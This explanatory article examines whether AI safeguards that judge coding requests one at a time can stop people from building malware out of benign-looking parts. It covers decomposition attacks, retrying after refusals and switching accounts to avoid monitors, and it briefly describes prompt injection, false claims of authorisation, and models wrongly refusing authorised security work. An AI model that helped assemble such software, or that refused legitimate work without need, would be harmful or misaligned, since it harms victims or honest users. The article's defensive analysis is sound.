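# Harmful software assembled from individually benign coding requests

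## The problem and its terms

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing data, spying on people, destroying files or locking them until the owner pays. Companies that offer AI models for programming train them to refuse to write malware, and some also run filters that block requests for it. In their simplest form, both safeguards judge one request at a time. But many parts of a malicious program also occur in ordinary software, so someone who asks for the parts separately and joins them later may end up with a harmful program without making any request that looked wrong. OpenAI reported a case of this kind in 2025.

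Can a model or filter that judges each request separately ever stop people from assembling harmful software out of benign requests? Do safeguards work better when they track a whole conversation, or everything a customer does over weeks? The answers depend largely on how much activity each safeguard can monitor, which depends on how the tools work.

### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little supervision. UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of course slides from 2026, divides the work between a model, a harness and an operating system. The model produces text, some of which is a request to use a tool, for example to run a command or change a file. The harness, an ordinary program wrapped around the model, checks the request against its rules and passes it to the operating system, which carries it out.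 The result goes back to the model as new text, and the model chooses the next step.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of calling another tool, which can take hundreds of tool calls. The user types very little. In one example from UT Austin, a two-sentence instruction to fix a bug starts six further processes on the computer.

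A model keeps no memory between calls, as Willison explains in *How coding agents work*, so the software around it resends the whole conversation every time. A model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), and when a conversation nears that limit, Codex replaces the history with a condensed version. The model's input for the tenth request in a session, meaning one continuous conversation or agent run, therefore normally includes the previous nine, perhaps in shortened form. It includes nothing from earlier sessions unless the surrounding software supplies it.

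### How refusal works

A refusal can come from the model's own training. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains that before GPT-5, OpenAI trained its production models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on how harmful the prompt appeared. This works quite well for openly harmful requests but badly for dual-use ones, where the same information serves good and bad ends. OpenAI's example is a question about the electrical set-up for igniting fireworks. The older o3 model treated the request as benign and supplied the full calculation, while GPT-5 withheld the figures and pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data. The newer training method scores the answer instead of the prompt. It penalises answers that break OpenAI's policies, with larger penalties for more serious violations, and rewards the rest for being helpful. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-5 was both safer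 and more helpful than o3, and its remaining mistakes were less severe.

Adjusting the level of detail in an answer probably helps less with pieces of code. A model can answer a question about fireworks in safe, general terms and leave out the risky details, but a request for a working function usually has one good answer, which is the same whoever asks.

A refusal can also come from a classifier, a separate AI system that runs alongside the model and blocks certain requests. In 2026 Anthropic published a detailed account of the classifiers around its Claude Fable 5 model, which sort cybersecurity requests into four groups. Anthropic intends to block all prohibited uses, such as developing malware, and, for now, high-risk dual uses, such as writing code that exploits a security flaw. It allows many low-risk dual uses and, in principle, all benign ones, such as debugging. The classifiers also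 block some harmless borderline requests because Anthropic chose to leave a safety margin. A wider margin catches more misuse but produces more false alarms, which are legitimate requests or users that a safeguard wrongly flags as malicious. Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* reproduces the service's error message for such a case, which includes a link for requesting an exemption.

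Per-request refusal is a decision, by a model or a filter, to answer or decline a request based on that request alone. A model that considers the earlier conversation before declining goes beyond per-request refusal.

### Why code differs from forbidden text

Unlike some text, code is seldom harmful on its face, because the harm usually depends on what someone does with it. An encryption routine, for example, scrambles a file so that only the holder of a key can read it. Backup software uses one so that a thief can't read a stolen backup. Ransomware uses one to lock a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment for the key. The two routines can be identical line for line. The uses differ in whose files are encrypted, who holds the key and whether the owner agreed, none of which appears in the code. Programmers and security specialists call code with both legitimate and harmful uses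 "dual-use".

Anthropic's list of prohibited uses includes "encryption-for-extortion", in which only the extortion makes the encryption prohibited. More generally, Anthropic writes that context separates legitimate high-risk security work from harmful work: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a general version of this argument in March 2024, in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They argue that whether an output does harm depends on the setting in which someone uses it. An adversary can hide that setting from the model, which then lacks the information it needs to decide correctly, and better training cannot supply it. Their main example is phishing, in which an email lures the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself is ordinary,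 and the harmful content is in the web page or attachment, which the model never receives. To make a model refuse every phishing email, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse must lie mainly outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. For phishing, these defences include email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

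They allow exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and their clearest case is sexual abuse material involving children. They first included non-consensual intimate images too, but withdrew that example when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person depicted consented. They still accept that a developer may reasonably refuse to generate any nudes, because this does much less harm than refusing to write emails. The same reasoning applies to malware, since refusing to write any ransomware would have almost no effect on honest programmers, whereas refusing to write any encryption code would hinder work on a great deal of ordinary software.

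Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles make them sound. A complete ransomware program is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's exception, and Anthropic treats it that way. Under its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, the block on ransomware development stays in place even for security professionals whom the company has vetted. The encryption routine alone falls under Narayanan and Kapoor's general rule. Their argument therefore gives good reason not to refuse requests for the parts, but little reason not to refuse a request for the finished program.

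A coding agent working in a project folder can now read the files around the part it is writing. This gives it far more context than a model has when it drafts a single email, although the user still decides what is in the folder.

### Piecewise assembly and its neighbours

Piecewise assembly means obtaining the parts of a harmful program through separate requests that each look legitimate, then joining them. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies the same pattern for harmful tasks of all kinds and calls it a decomposition attack. In the paper's scenario, the attacker has access to a strong model with safeguards and a weak model without any. The strong model would refuse the harmful task, while the weak one would attempt it and fail. The attacker therefore asks the strong model harmless-looking questions and uses the weak one for the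 rest.

Piecewise assembly differs from jailbreaking, though people often conflate the two. A jailbreak prompts a model to answer an openly harmful request despite its safeguards, and a better safeguard might detect that request. In piecewise assembly the attacker has no safeguard to get around because, as Brown and colleagues note, nobody needs to trick a model into answering a benign question. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same distinction, regarding jailbreaks as potentially fixable and misuse that breaches no safeguard as the more fundamental difficulty.

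In piecewise assembly the user is a threat to other people, whereas in prompt injection an outsider attacks through an innocent user's agent. The outsider plants text in a web page or file that the agent will read, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction. Willison warns that the agent's tools can then do real damage. Defences against prompt injection protect the user from outsiders.

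In a false claim of authorisation, someone makes a plainly risky request and lies that a company has hired them to test its defences. A provider can check such claims. For example, applicants to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* must give details of who they are and what security work they do before the company relaxes its blocks. Piecewise assembly doesn't require this lie, because nobody has to justify asking for an ordinary function. An attacker may combine several of these methods, but a defence against one does not stop the others.

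### The levels of judgement

If a single request does not reveal its purpose, a defender can look at more than that request. A defender can judge misuse at five levels, and each misses different cases.

| Level | In view | Out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The latest message and any code or text that comes with it | Earlier requests, and what the user does with the answer |
| Session | The whole conversation or agent run, including commands and their results | Other sessions, and details that drop out when software condenses a long history |
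| Account | One customer's activity across sessions, as far as the provider stores it | Work the customer does elsewhere or under another name |
| Linked accounts | Signs that several accounts belong to the same person or group | Activity with other providers, or on models that people run on their own machines |
| Effects outside the platform | Malicious programs in circulation, attacks, victims | In many cases, which model helped, if any did |

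A session-level defence evaluates the whole session rather than only the latest request. An account-level defence evaluates a user's activity across sessions. Either may involve intent tracking, which uses accumulated requests and actions to estimate what a user is trying to build.

Narayanan and Kapoor thought accounts were much easier to judge than individual queries. An account may include hundreds of queries, a human analyst can take time to review them, and an attack that has already happened can be evidence of the user's intent. They also admitted that developers had published too little for anyone to know how well such monitoring worked. Brown and colleagues describe a defender with similar powers. It tracks each user across separate conversations by a stable identifier and tries to block malicious users without interfering with anyone else.

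That assumes stored records, but some customers pay for a service that keeps none. Bolin mentions such customers as one reason Codex resends the conversation each time instead of relying on a copy held by OpenAI. Anthropic, by contrast, requires users of its verification programme by default to let it retain data so that it can monitor for misuse. The approach also assumes a stable identifier, but a determined attacker can move between accounts. Brown and colleagues answer that each new account takes effort to create and that the switching may stand out to the provider. This is plausible, but they did not measure it.

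Any wider view also takes in many honest people. The lower the base rate, which is the share of users or requests that are malicious, the larger the share of alarms that will be false.

The levels can work together. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra to be able to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. The same request can therefore get a different answer depending on what OpenAI has learned about the user.

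### Misuse uplift

Not every part that a model hands over makes a difference. Criminals can buy or download many tools and services ready-made (commodity components), and programmers can get a well-tested encryption routine free of charge from any number of public code libraries. A model that supplies one has saved the attacker a short search. What matters is misuse uplift: the success a guarded model adds to what the misuser could achieve with freely available tools. Brown and colleagues give it a formula:

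Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

Let T be a set of harmful tasks. r_attack(T) is the share of these tasks that an attacker completes with the help of the strong, guarded model, using any method. r_weak(T) is the share that a weak, unguarded model completes when the attacker asks it directly. If the attacker completes 50 of 100 tasks with the guarded model and the weak model completes 30 alone, the uplift is the difference, 20 percentage points. If the weak model also completes 50, the uplift is zero, no matter how freely the guarded model answered.

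The subtraction rules out much apparent evidence. Brown and colleagues found that internet searches and unguarded models with downloadable weights were enough to solve most tasks in existing safety tests, so success on those tasks does not show that the guarded model contributed anything. A fair test needs tasks that the weak model fails, the guarded model refuses, and a capable model would solve if it did not refuse. For malware, counting the parts an attacker obtained is therefore a poor measure of uplift, which has to come from parts that are hard to find elsewhere or from help making the parts work together.

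The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw at that time, when no other tool could find it, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak gives an attacker nothing today because every security scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, Anthropic tries to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, and is less strict about the rest.

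The formula counts completed tasks but not the time they take. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who already has a copy of the same model may still gain a good deal from a provider's much faster hardware. They also treat the weak model as an inexpensive and imperfect substitute for a person without expertise. A practised malware author starts with more skill, so the same answers may be worth less to them, or may be useful only because they save time.

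## Theory: what judging requests one at a time can and cannot do

The theoretical argument against per-request refusal is that whoever decides must make the same decision in two cases that look the same to them. This indistinguishability argument has three premises.

1. Honest and malicious users send some identical requests.
2. A rule that receives only the request must treat identical requests alike.
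3. A malicious user can obtain every part of a harmful program through requests that honest users also send.

The first two premises mean that the rule either serves both users or refuses both. If the third also holds, a provider cannot use the rule to stop the malicious user without also refusing honest users. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that better classification of the current request cannot solve the problem, because the request does not contain the fact that distinguishes the two users.

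The second premise is a matter of logic, and it holds even if the filter decides partly by chance. A filter that refuses some function 1% of the time refuses it equally often to honest and malicious users. Sun and colleagues set 1% as the highest acceptable refusal rate for honest users who want the same functions as an attacker. Their test set has 91 harmful tasks that need 365 functions, or about four per task. If a filter refused each function 1% of the time, an attacker who needed four would receive all of them about 96% of the time (0.99⁴).

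A model normally receives the earlier conversation along with the current request, so the argument applies in full only to requests made in separate sessions and to filters that read one message at a time.

### How far the premises hold

Requests often include more than a description of a function, and details such as a target, an employer or a reason can reveal the purpose. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three cybersecurity experts helped to choose 150 requests from 300 candidates. Fifty had a clear legitimate purpose, fifty asked for help that could directly enable an attack, and fifty were ambiguous, either because the help was dual-use or because the request left out details such as the target or who had authorised the work. The experts could therefore classify many requests from the wording alone. The set does not show how common ambiguous requests are, because the research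 team made the three groups equal. The team also kept only requests that all three experts thought belonged in their group, which probably removed the hardest cases.

Wording is also an unreliable sign of purpose. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in defending computer systems, so every refusal was a false alarm. The models refused 12.2% of the time overall, with rates from 6.6% for an open-source model to 19.5% for one with a stronger focus on safety. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of requests that meant the same without them. Stating that the work was authorised did not remove the difference. The study included no malicious users, so it can't show how many of them a model would catch by relying on the same words. Classifiers that read a model's internal activity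 instead of the text have a similar weakness. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), the main ones blocked most of the harmless requests that matched harmful ones.

The most doubtful premise is that honest users ask for every part of a malicious program. Some parts have few honest uses, and a filter can concentrate its refusals on those. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the ratio of offensive to defensive use may matter more than the frequency of defensive use alone. A small calculation supports this. Suppose one function accounts for 1% of honest requests for sensitive functions. A filter that always refuses only this function turns away 1% of those honest requests, but it stops every harmful program that needs the function, unless the attacker can write it or find it elsewhere. In the calculation, spreading the same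 number of refusals evenly stopped about 4% of attacks.

Sun and colleagues' results are not evidence for or against this possibility, because their study included only tasks whose parts a per-request filter ought to allow. The results show what follows when every part has honest users, but the researchers did not estimate how many real malicious programs meet that condition.

Splitting a program into parts also takes effort. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that the attacker must know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. In their extreme example, a model that will output any letter of the alphabet has, in a sense, supplied the pieces of every forbidden text, but only someone who already knows the text can put the letters in order. This applies less strictly to software, but a person who can specify every part still needs less help than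 one who can only describe the result.

An attacker can use other models for some of this work. The attacker in Sun and colleagues' analysis has a local model that can divide the task but can't complete it. As freely available models improve, piecewise assembly will probably require less skill, although the guarded model will also provide less uplift.

The argument therefore establishes a trade-off, but refusal can still be useful. A provider can refuse whole malicious programs, and it can often refuse the rarer parts too, with moderate inconvenience to honest users. *A Content-Based Framework* adds that a model can also give a partial answer. However, an honest user and a malicious user who send the same request would still receive the same partial answer.

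### Why no filter can recognise every harmful program

Older theory concerns a different limit, on what anyone can learn by inspecting a program. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can correctly separate all viruses from all other programs by examining them. His *Computer Viruses* (1987) defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself.

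The proof assumes that a perfect detector exists and derives a contradiction. Someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict implies. If the detector classes the program as a virus, the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If the detector classes it as harmless, it infects other programs, so it is a virus. The detector is wrong either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist. Computer scientists call the question of whether a program is a virus undecidable, meaning that no procedure answers it correctly in every case. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review similar proofs for other tasks in malware analysis, including detecting behaviour that begins only after some trigger.

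Cohen wrote that no detection scheme catches every virus, but that any particular virus can be detected by some scheme. He suggested accepting some false positives and false negatives to catch many viruses, for example by reporting events that are rare in normal use once they pass a threshold. He also noted that an attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it.

Cohen also considered judging programs by their behaviour, but ran into the dual-use problem, because a virus uses the same ordinary computer services as legitimate programs. One of his examples is a program that spreads from file to file, compressing each one to save space and asking permission every time. It meets his definition of a virus but does no harm.

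Glukhov and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to language models in a 2023 paper. They rely on Rice's theorem, by which no general procedure can decide whether a program's behaviour has a given property, except for trivial properties that every program has or none has. If a provider defines "harmful" by what a program does, no filter can correctly judge every program that enters or leaves a model. The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, and they concede that it does not technically apply to real ones, but they argue that checking what a program does is also hard in practice, especially when its author is trying to hide it.

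A second theorem in the same paper covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that a model can apply any reversible transformation to its text, such as encryption, and that a filter must forbid the transformed text whenever it would forbid the original. If the filter's designer cannot know which transformations the recipient can reverse, any output might be a forbidden text in disguise. The only consistent policies are then to allow everything or nothing. No working filter has to meet a standard this strict, and the theorem does not rule out checking the model's inputs.

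In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for filters that run much faster than the model they protect. Their proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed, long time to solve. They construct models for which no such filter can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones, because the model has time to solve a puzzle hidden in the prompt and the filter does not. They admit that these models behave in a contrived way, but argue that the weakness is more general and that judgement must therefore lie inside the model. Judgement inside the model would not be enough against piecewise assembly, because a model that receives one ordinary request has no more information about its purpose than a filter has.

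These proofs do not always apply to piecewise assembly. They concern harm that is present in a program or prompt but difficult to find, whereas in piecewise assembly the individual request may contain no harm at all. Even a perfect detector could identify only what an encryption routine does, not whose files the user meant to encrypt. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the matter as a security problem, with access controls and user monitoring. The indistinguishability argument supports that advice better than undecidability does.

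### Harmless answers that combine

Database researchers faced a similar problem long before language models existed. Suppose a company keeps salaries confidential but lets staff ask for the total pay of any group of nine or more. If the total for ten people is $620,000 and the total for nine of them is $555,000, the tenth earns $65,000. Both answers were within the rules, and neither alone revealed anyone's salary.

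Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* describes the medical equivalent. One query counts everyone in a database who has the sickle cell trait, and another does the same count but leaves out a named man. The difference between the two counts shows whether he has the trait. Encrypting the database would not prevent this, because nobody has broken into it.

One remedy, called query auditing, is to check each new query against the earlier ones and refuse any that would complete a disclosure. It is the database counterpart of a session-level or account-level defence. In the payroll example, an auditor that had already given the total for ten people would refuse to give the total for nine of them. Dwork reports two main difficulties: checking queries against their history is computationally infeasible in general, and a refusal can itself disclose the secret.

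*Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives a short example of the second difficulty. A database holds three secret numbers. A user asks for their sum and receives the answer 15, then asks for the largest, and the auditor refuses. If the largest were 7, for example, the answer would not reveal which number it was, and the auditor would have no reason to refuse. The answer would expose an individual number only if all three were equal, so the user can conclude that each is 5.

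An auditor can avoid this leak by basing refusals only on what the user already knows, which is the queries so far and their answers. The user could then predict each refusal without access to the data, so the refusal reveals nothing new. Shmatikov calls such an auditor "simulatable". It has to refuse more often. In the example, it would have to refuse to give the largest number whenever it had already given the sum, because it could not check whether the three numbers were equal. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) later proposed a method that covers sums, maximums and several other kinds of query without leaking information through refusals.

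Dwork prefers to give slightly inaccurate answers. In the payroll case, random errors of a few thousand dollars in each total would hide an individual salary while leaving the totals useful. Allowing more questions requires larger errors. Dwork presents a proof about a database that holds one yes-or-no fact per person. If the error in every answer is at most 1/401 of the number of people, someone who could ask about every possible group could recover at least 99% of the facts. Differential privacy, the method that grew out of this work, sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's presence in the data can change the probability of any answer.

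Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, brought the idea of limited leakage to language models. Instead of classing each answer as permitted or forbidden, they measure how much closer it brings the user to a forbidden conclusion:

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

Here p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the user gives to the correct answer to a forbidden question before and after consulting the model. If the probability rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02. The formula multiplies by p_after because a user who is still almost certainly wrong has gained little that is dangerous.

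To guarantee a limit on total leakage, a provider could cap the expected leakage from each answer at a small amount, ε. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the leakage over k separate conversations is then at most k × ε, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. That term disappears under certain conditions, such as when the answers are independent given what the user believed at the start. Without it, a cap of 0.1 per answer limits the total over 20 answers to 2, which is enough to allow the rise from 10% to 90%. To give 200 answers under the same total, the provider would have to lower the cap to 0.01 per answer. The theorem gives an upper bound, so real users may learn much less, but the provider cannot guarantee it.

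The protection also limits what honest users can learn. A further theorem caps what they can learn from an answer at ε plus a margin that grows, roughly, with how far their question differs from the forbidden one. Someone asking about an unrelated subject loses little information, but a security researcher whose question nearly coincides with the attacker's can learn little more than the attacker is allowed to. This restates the indistinguishability argument in terms of information.

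Some of this carries over to code. A provider that checks every answer separately can miss what the answers amount to together, and a provider that keeps a history needs to know which requests belong to the same person. In other respects the analogy is poor:

- The salary is in the company's database and perhaps nowhere else, whereas many parts of a program are freely available elsewhere.
- Subtracting one total from another takes no skill and always works. Joining pieces of code can take a good deal of skill, and the result may fail.
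- A slightly inaccurate total is still useful, but a slightly inaccurate function is a bug for honest and malicious users alike. The most successful remedy in database privacy is therefore mostly unavailable.
- A refusal about salaries can reveal a salary. A refusal to write code shows the user something about where the filter draws its line, but does not supply the code.
- The company knows in advance which facts are secret, and disclosing one is a breach whoever receives it. No provider can list every harmful program, and a set of parts that makes a harmful program may also make a lawful one.

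The leakage measure fits code imperfectly for a related reason. It works best for questions with a known correct answer, such as the multiple-choice questions in Glukhov and colleagues' evaluation. With code, a person may know exactly what a program has to do and still gain a great deal from receiving a working one.

### The arithmetic of rare misuse

A safeguard that tracks multiple requests can combine signs that are weak on their own. How much this helps depends heavily on the base rate, and the results are often worse than people expect. The figures below are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

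Suppose that 1 user in 100,000 is building malware, and that a safeguard records requests that such a user is 1.5 times as likely to make as an honest user is. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, each independent request multiplies the odds that the user is malicious by 1.5. After 20 requests, the odds have grown by a factor of about 3,325, from 1 in 100,000 to roughly 1 in 30, so the probability that the user is malicious is still only about 3%.

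| Independent requests | Growth in the odds of malice | Probability that the user is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 times | 0.06% |
| 20 | 3,325 times | 3% |
| 30 | about 192,000 times | 66% |
| 40 | about 11 million times | 99% |

A provider that banned everyone who reached the 20-request mark would ban about 30 honest users for each malicious one. After twenty more requests of the same kind, it could be nearly certain that a user was malicious. Longer records therefore help, but only if each request carries some evidence. Requests that honest and malicious users make equally often don't change the odds that a user is malicious, however many there are.

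False alarms accumulate as a user makes more requests. If a filter wrongly flags only 0.1% of honest requests, an honest user who makes 400 of them has about a 33% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.999^400). Four hundred is not an extreme number if the filter judges every tool call that a coding agent makes. To flag only 1% of such users, the filter would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 40,000 requests. A provider that suspends accounts after a single alarm therefore needs a far more accurate filter than a provider that only declines the flagged request.

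The low base rate of malicious accounts affects account-level defences more directly. Suppose that 1 account in 10,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches 90% of malicious accounts but wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Among a million accounts, it would flag 90 of the 100 malicious ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts would be malicious. For half of the flagged accounts to be malicious, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000.

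Such a detector is still useful to human reviewers because it narrows a million accounts to about 10,000 and keeps 90 of the 100 that matter. It would be a poor basis for automatic bans. Experiments are needed to measure how accurate actual detectors are, but a high detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate and an estimate of how rare misuse is.

### When requests depend on one another

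All three calculations change if the events in them are dependent, as they usually are in programming. Someone who asks for one part of a backup program is likely to ask for the others, so the provider learns less from the later requests than from the first.

Suppose that the 20 requests in the first calculation come from five tasks, and that within each task the first request makes the rest predictable, whether or not the user is malicious. The provider then has five independent signs instead of 20. The odds of malice grow by a factor of about 7.6, to a probability of only about 1 in 13,000. A safeguard that treated all 20 requests as independent would put the probability at 3%, overstating the risk by a factor of about 400. This error would mainly affect honest people who work on one sensitive subject for a long time, such as security researchers.

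Dependence between requests can also help the defender, because a combination may be much more revealing than its parts. Suppose 10% of honest users and 10% of malicious users request each of two functions. Neither request alone is evidence of malice. But if only 0.1% of honest users request both, while every malicious user who requests one also requests the other, then a malicious user is 100 times as likely as an honest one to request the pair. A safeguard that scored each request separately and added up the scores would miss this, however long its record. This is the best theoretical reason for intent tracking, although at a base rate of 1 malicious user in 100,000, even this pair raises the probability of malice only to about 0.1%.

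Dependence between errors changes which users receive false alarms, but not the average number. A 0.1% error rate over 400 requests produces an average of 0.4 false alarms per honest user either way. If the errors fall at random, about a third of users receive at least one. If they come in runs of ten for the same people, only 4% of users receive any, but those users will find the service almost unusable. Dependence also matters for a second check on flagged accounts, which helps only to the extent that it uses different evidence. An independent second detector of the same quality would raise the malicious share of flagged accounts from under 1% to about 45%, whereas one that used the same evidence in the same way would flag mostly the same honest users again.

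To combine evidence across requests, the provider must know which requests to combine. Sun and colleagues show that the original difficulty can recur at this step. They imagine three accounts that each request one part of a harmful program. In one version, three unrelated people send the requests and each keeps their own answer. In the other, one person controls all three accounts and joins the answers elsewhere. The provider's records are identical in both versions, so a monitor using only those records must act the same way in both, however much computing power it has.

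In their analysis, whether a monitor can still be useful depends on how honest users behave. If honest users mostly request these functions through long-standing accounts, and attackers through new ones, the provider can be stricter with new accounts with little effect on honest users. If honest requests also come from new accounts that look the same, stricter treatment affects honest users and attackers equally. Even the favourable case assumes that the attacker follows a fixed plan and does not try again after a refusal. Sun and colleagues prove that if attackers can retry and learn from refusals, the attackers' chance of success approaches certainty for any fixed, low rate of refusals to honest users.

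The proof covers monitors that work from requests, account details and whatever a provider can calculate from them. It does not cover monitors that also have independent evidence, such as a verified identity, proof that a system's owner has authorised the work, or a trustworthy record of what the code did when it ran. Coding agents may give a provider more such records than chatbots did, but only while the user runs the code through the agent. If the user copies the parts out and joins them on another machine, the provider must again rely on the requests.

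## Criminal markets: how malware makers divide the work

Criminals already build attacks from parts, many of which they buy from one another. Research on their markets gives some idea of what a person could get without an AI model, and of what stays difficult even with the parts in hand. Both affect how much a model's refusal can achieve.

### Who does what, and what they know

Early computer criminals had to do everything themselves. A spammer sent the emails, built the shop, stocked the goods and took the payments. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, surveys the research on how this changed. It divides the trade into profit centres, which take money from victims, and support centres, which sell other criminals the means to do so. Its main example is a spammer who sells fake designer handbags on Twitter. The spammer buys fake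 accounts from one group, which pays other people to get past Twitter's registration checks. Others host the shop, process the card payments and ship the bags, so a single scam can involve a dozen parties.

Malware has a similar division of labour. The table gives the main roles in simplified form, and one person may fill several.

| Role | What the person contributes | What the person can leave to others |
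|---|---|---|
| Developer | The malicious program | Finding and infecting victims |
| Distributor | Infected computers in bulk | What the client's program does once it is installed |
| Access seller | A way into an organisation's network | The attack that follows |
| Ransomware affiliate | The attack on a chosen victim | Writing the software and running the payment system |
| Money launderer | A route from criminal proceeds to spendable money | The crime that produced the proceeds |

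Specialists can know little about most of the operation. Thomas and colleagues point out that someone who advertises for a criminal shop need not understand how it handles payments, hosting or delivery. But that person usually knows that the business is criminal. Thomas and colleagues define support centres as having no credible lawful use, so the people who run them can hardly mistake their purpose.

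A few people do contribute without knowing it. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the EU police agency's annual cybercrime assessment, warns that minors who rent out cryptocurrency wallets may be laundering money unknowingly. It adds that some cybercriminals carry out attacks for a foreign state without realising who the customer is.

A model that writes an ordinary encryption routine is more like the minor with the wallet than like the developer of a malicious program. Criminal markets are therefore better evidence about which parts are available than about how an unwitting contributor behaves.

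### How much criminals can buy

The sale of infections is one of the best-documented trades. A pay-per-install service gets a client's program running on as many computers as the client pays for. For *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, Caballero, Grier and colleagues infiltrated four of these services between August 2010 and February 2011. They wrote software that imitated the services' own programs and so received the clients' malware without infecting anyone. They connected from 15 countries because the services sold infections by region.

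Caballero and colleagues collected 1,060,895 files, of which 9,153 were distinct. In one month of these files, they found 12 of the 20 malware families that a security company had listed as the most common. The true number may have been higher, since other services existed and three names on the list were too vague to match. A thousand infections cost $100 to $180 in the most sought-after countries and $7 to $8 in the cheapest. They observe that, at those prices, a criminal who lost a network of infected computers to the police could simply buy another.

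Clients also seem to have used more than one service. Seven of the 20 malware families that the team downloaded most often in August 2010 came through multiple services, although three of the seven were kits that separate owners may have been using. Nobody in the trade could see all of it. Clients did not see how a service infected computers, and could not check whether it had installed other people's malware on the same machines.

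Companies that operate openly also use this business model. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* examined four of the largest commercial networks, whose clients mostly made programs that inserted advertisements, changed browser settings or offered to clean up the computer. These clients paid between $0.10 and $1.50 per installation. The networks accounted for more than 60 million attempted downloads a week, nearly three times as many as malware. Paying a stranger to install software is therefore not a reliable sign of crime, and neither is asking for an encryption routine.

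In *Manufacturing Compromise*, Grier, Ballard and colleagues (2012) studied a related trade in exploit kits, packages that attack the browsers of people who visit a malicious web page. They analysed 77,000 malicious web addresses, which delivered more than 10,000 programs, and ran those programs on isolated computers. At least 32 malware families were spreading this way. One kit, Blackhole, accounted for 29% of the addresses.

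Sellers in this market gradually took over more of the work. At first they sold the kit as software that the buyer had to install and maintain. Blackhole's makers also rented out servers with the kit already running, at prices from $50 an hour to $500 a month, including updates and support. Other services sold finished infections, so the client only had to supply a program. Grier and colleagues describe the result as a separation between breaking into computers and making money from them. Buyers were evidently willing to pay for assembly as well as for the pieces.

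These studies looked at trades that were already thriving, and Thomas and colleagues left open how widely criminals bought parts. In *Plug and Prey?*, van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) tried to measure this more broadly. They listed the parts that common criminal businesses need, then looked for them on eight anonymous online marketplaces that operated between 2011 and 2017, from the original Silk Road to AlphaBay. Their data covered about 44,000 listings and more than 564,000 transactions. They labelled 1,500 listings by hand to train a program that sorted the rest, and used customer feedback as a stand-in for sales.

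Every kind of part was for sale, but most sold poorly. Of roughly 259,000 pieces of feedback on parts for criminal businesses, about 91% concerned "cash-out", mostly stolen card details and ways of turning them into money. Less than 1% concerned malware. The revenue figures imply that malware earned about $58,000 over the whole period, compared with about $7.9 million for cash-out. The choice within each category was also narrow. For example, ransomware dominated the malware listings, and many listings for other parts were only tutorials, which Van Wegberg and colleagues distinguish from doing the work for the buyer. They conclude that the trade in parts was "spottier" than earlier research had assumed, and that bottlenecks probably remained.

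Their explanation comes from the economics of outsourcing. Strangers can easily trade standard goods because either side can find someone else to trade with if a deal goes wrong. A part made for one customer's purpose is harder to trade because neither side can easily replace the other. They therefore expected criminals to make highly customised malware themselves or commission it from people they trusted.

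The study probably understates the trade in malware because it left out subscription services, affiliate programmes and markets in languages other than English. Ransomware in particular has moved towards affiliate programmes. The study is still good evidence that a newcomer could not buy every necessary part from a catalogue.

Buying from criminals is also risky. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) argues that a market has to solve serious trust problems before real products change hands. Otherwise, buyers end up with repackaged malware or years-old password collections. Europol reports that criminal marketplaces had shorter lives in 2025, that mistrust was widespread among their users, and that administrators often disappeared with customers' money.

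### Ransomware as a packaged service

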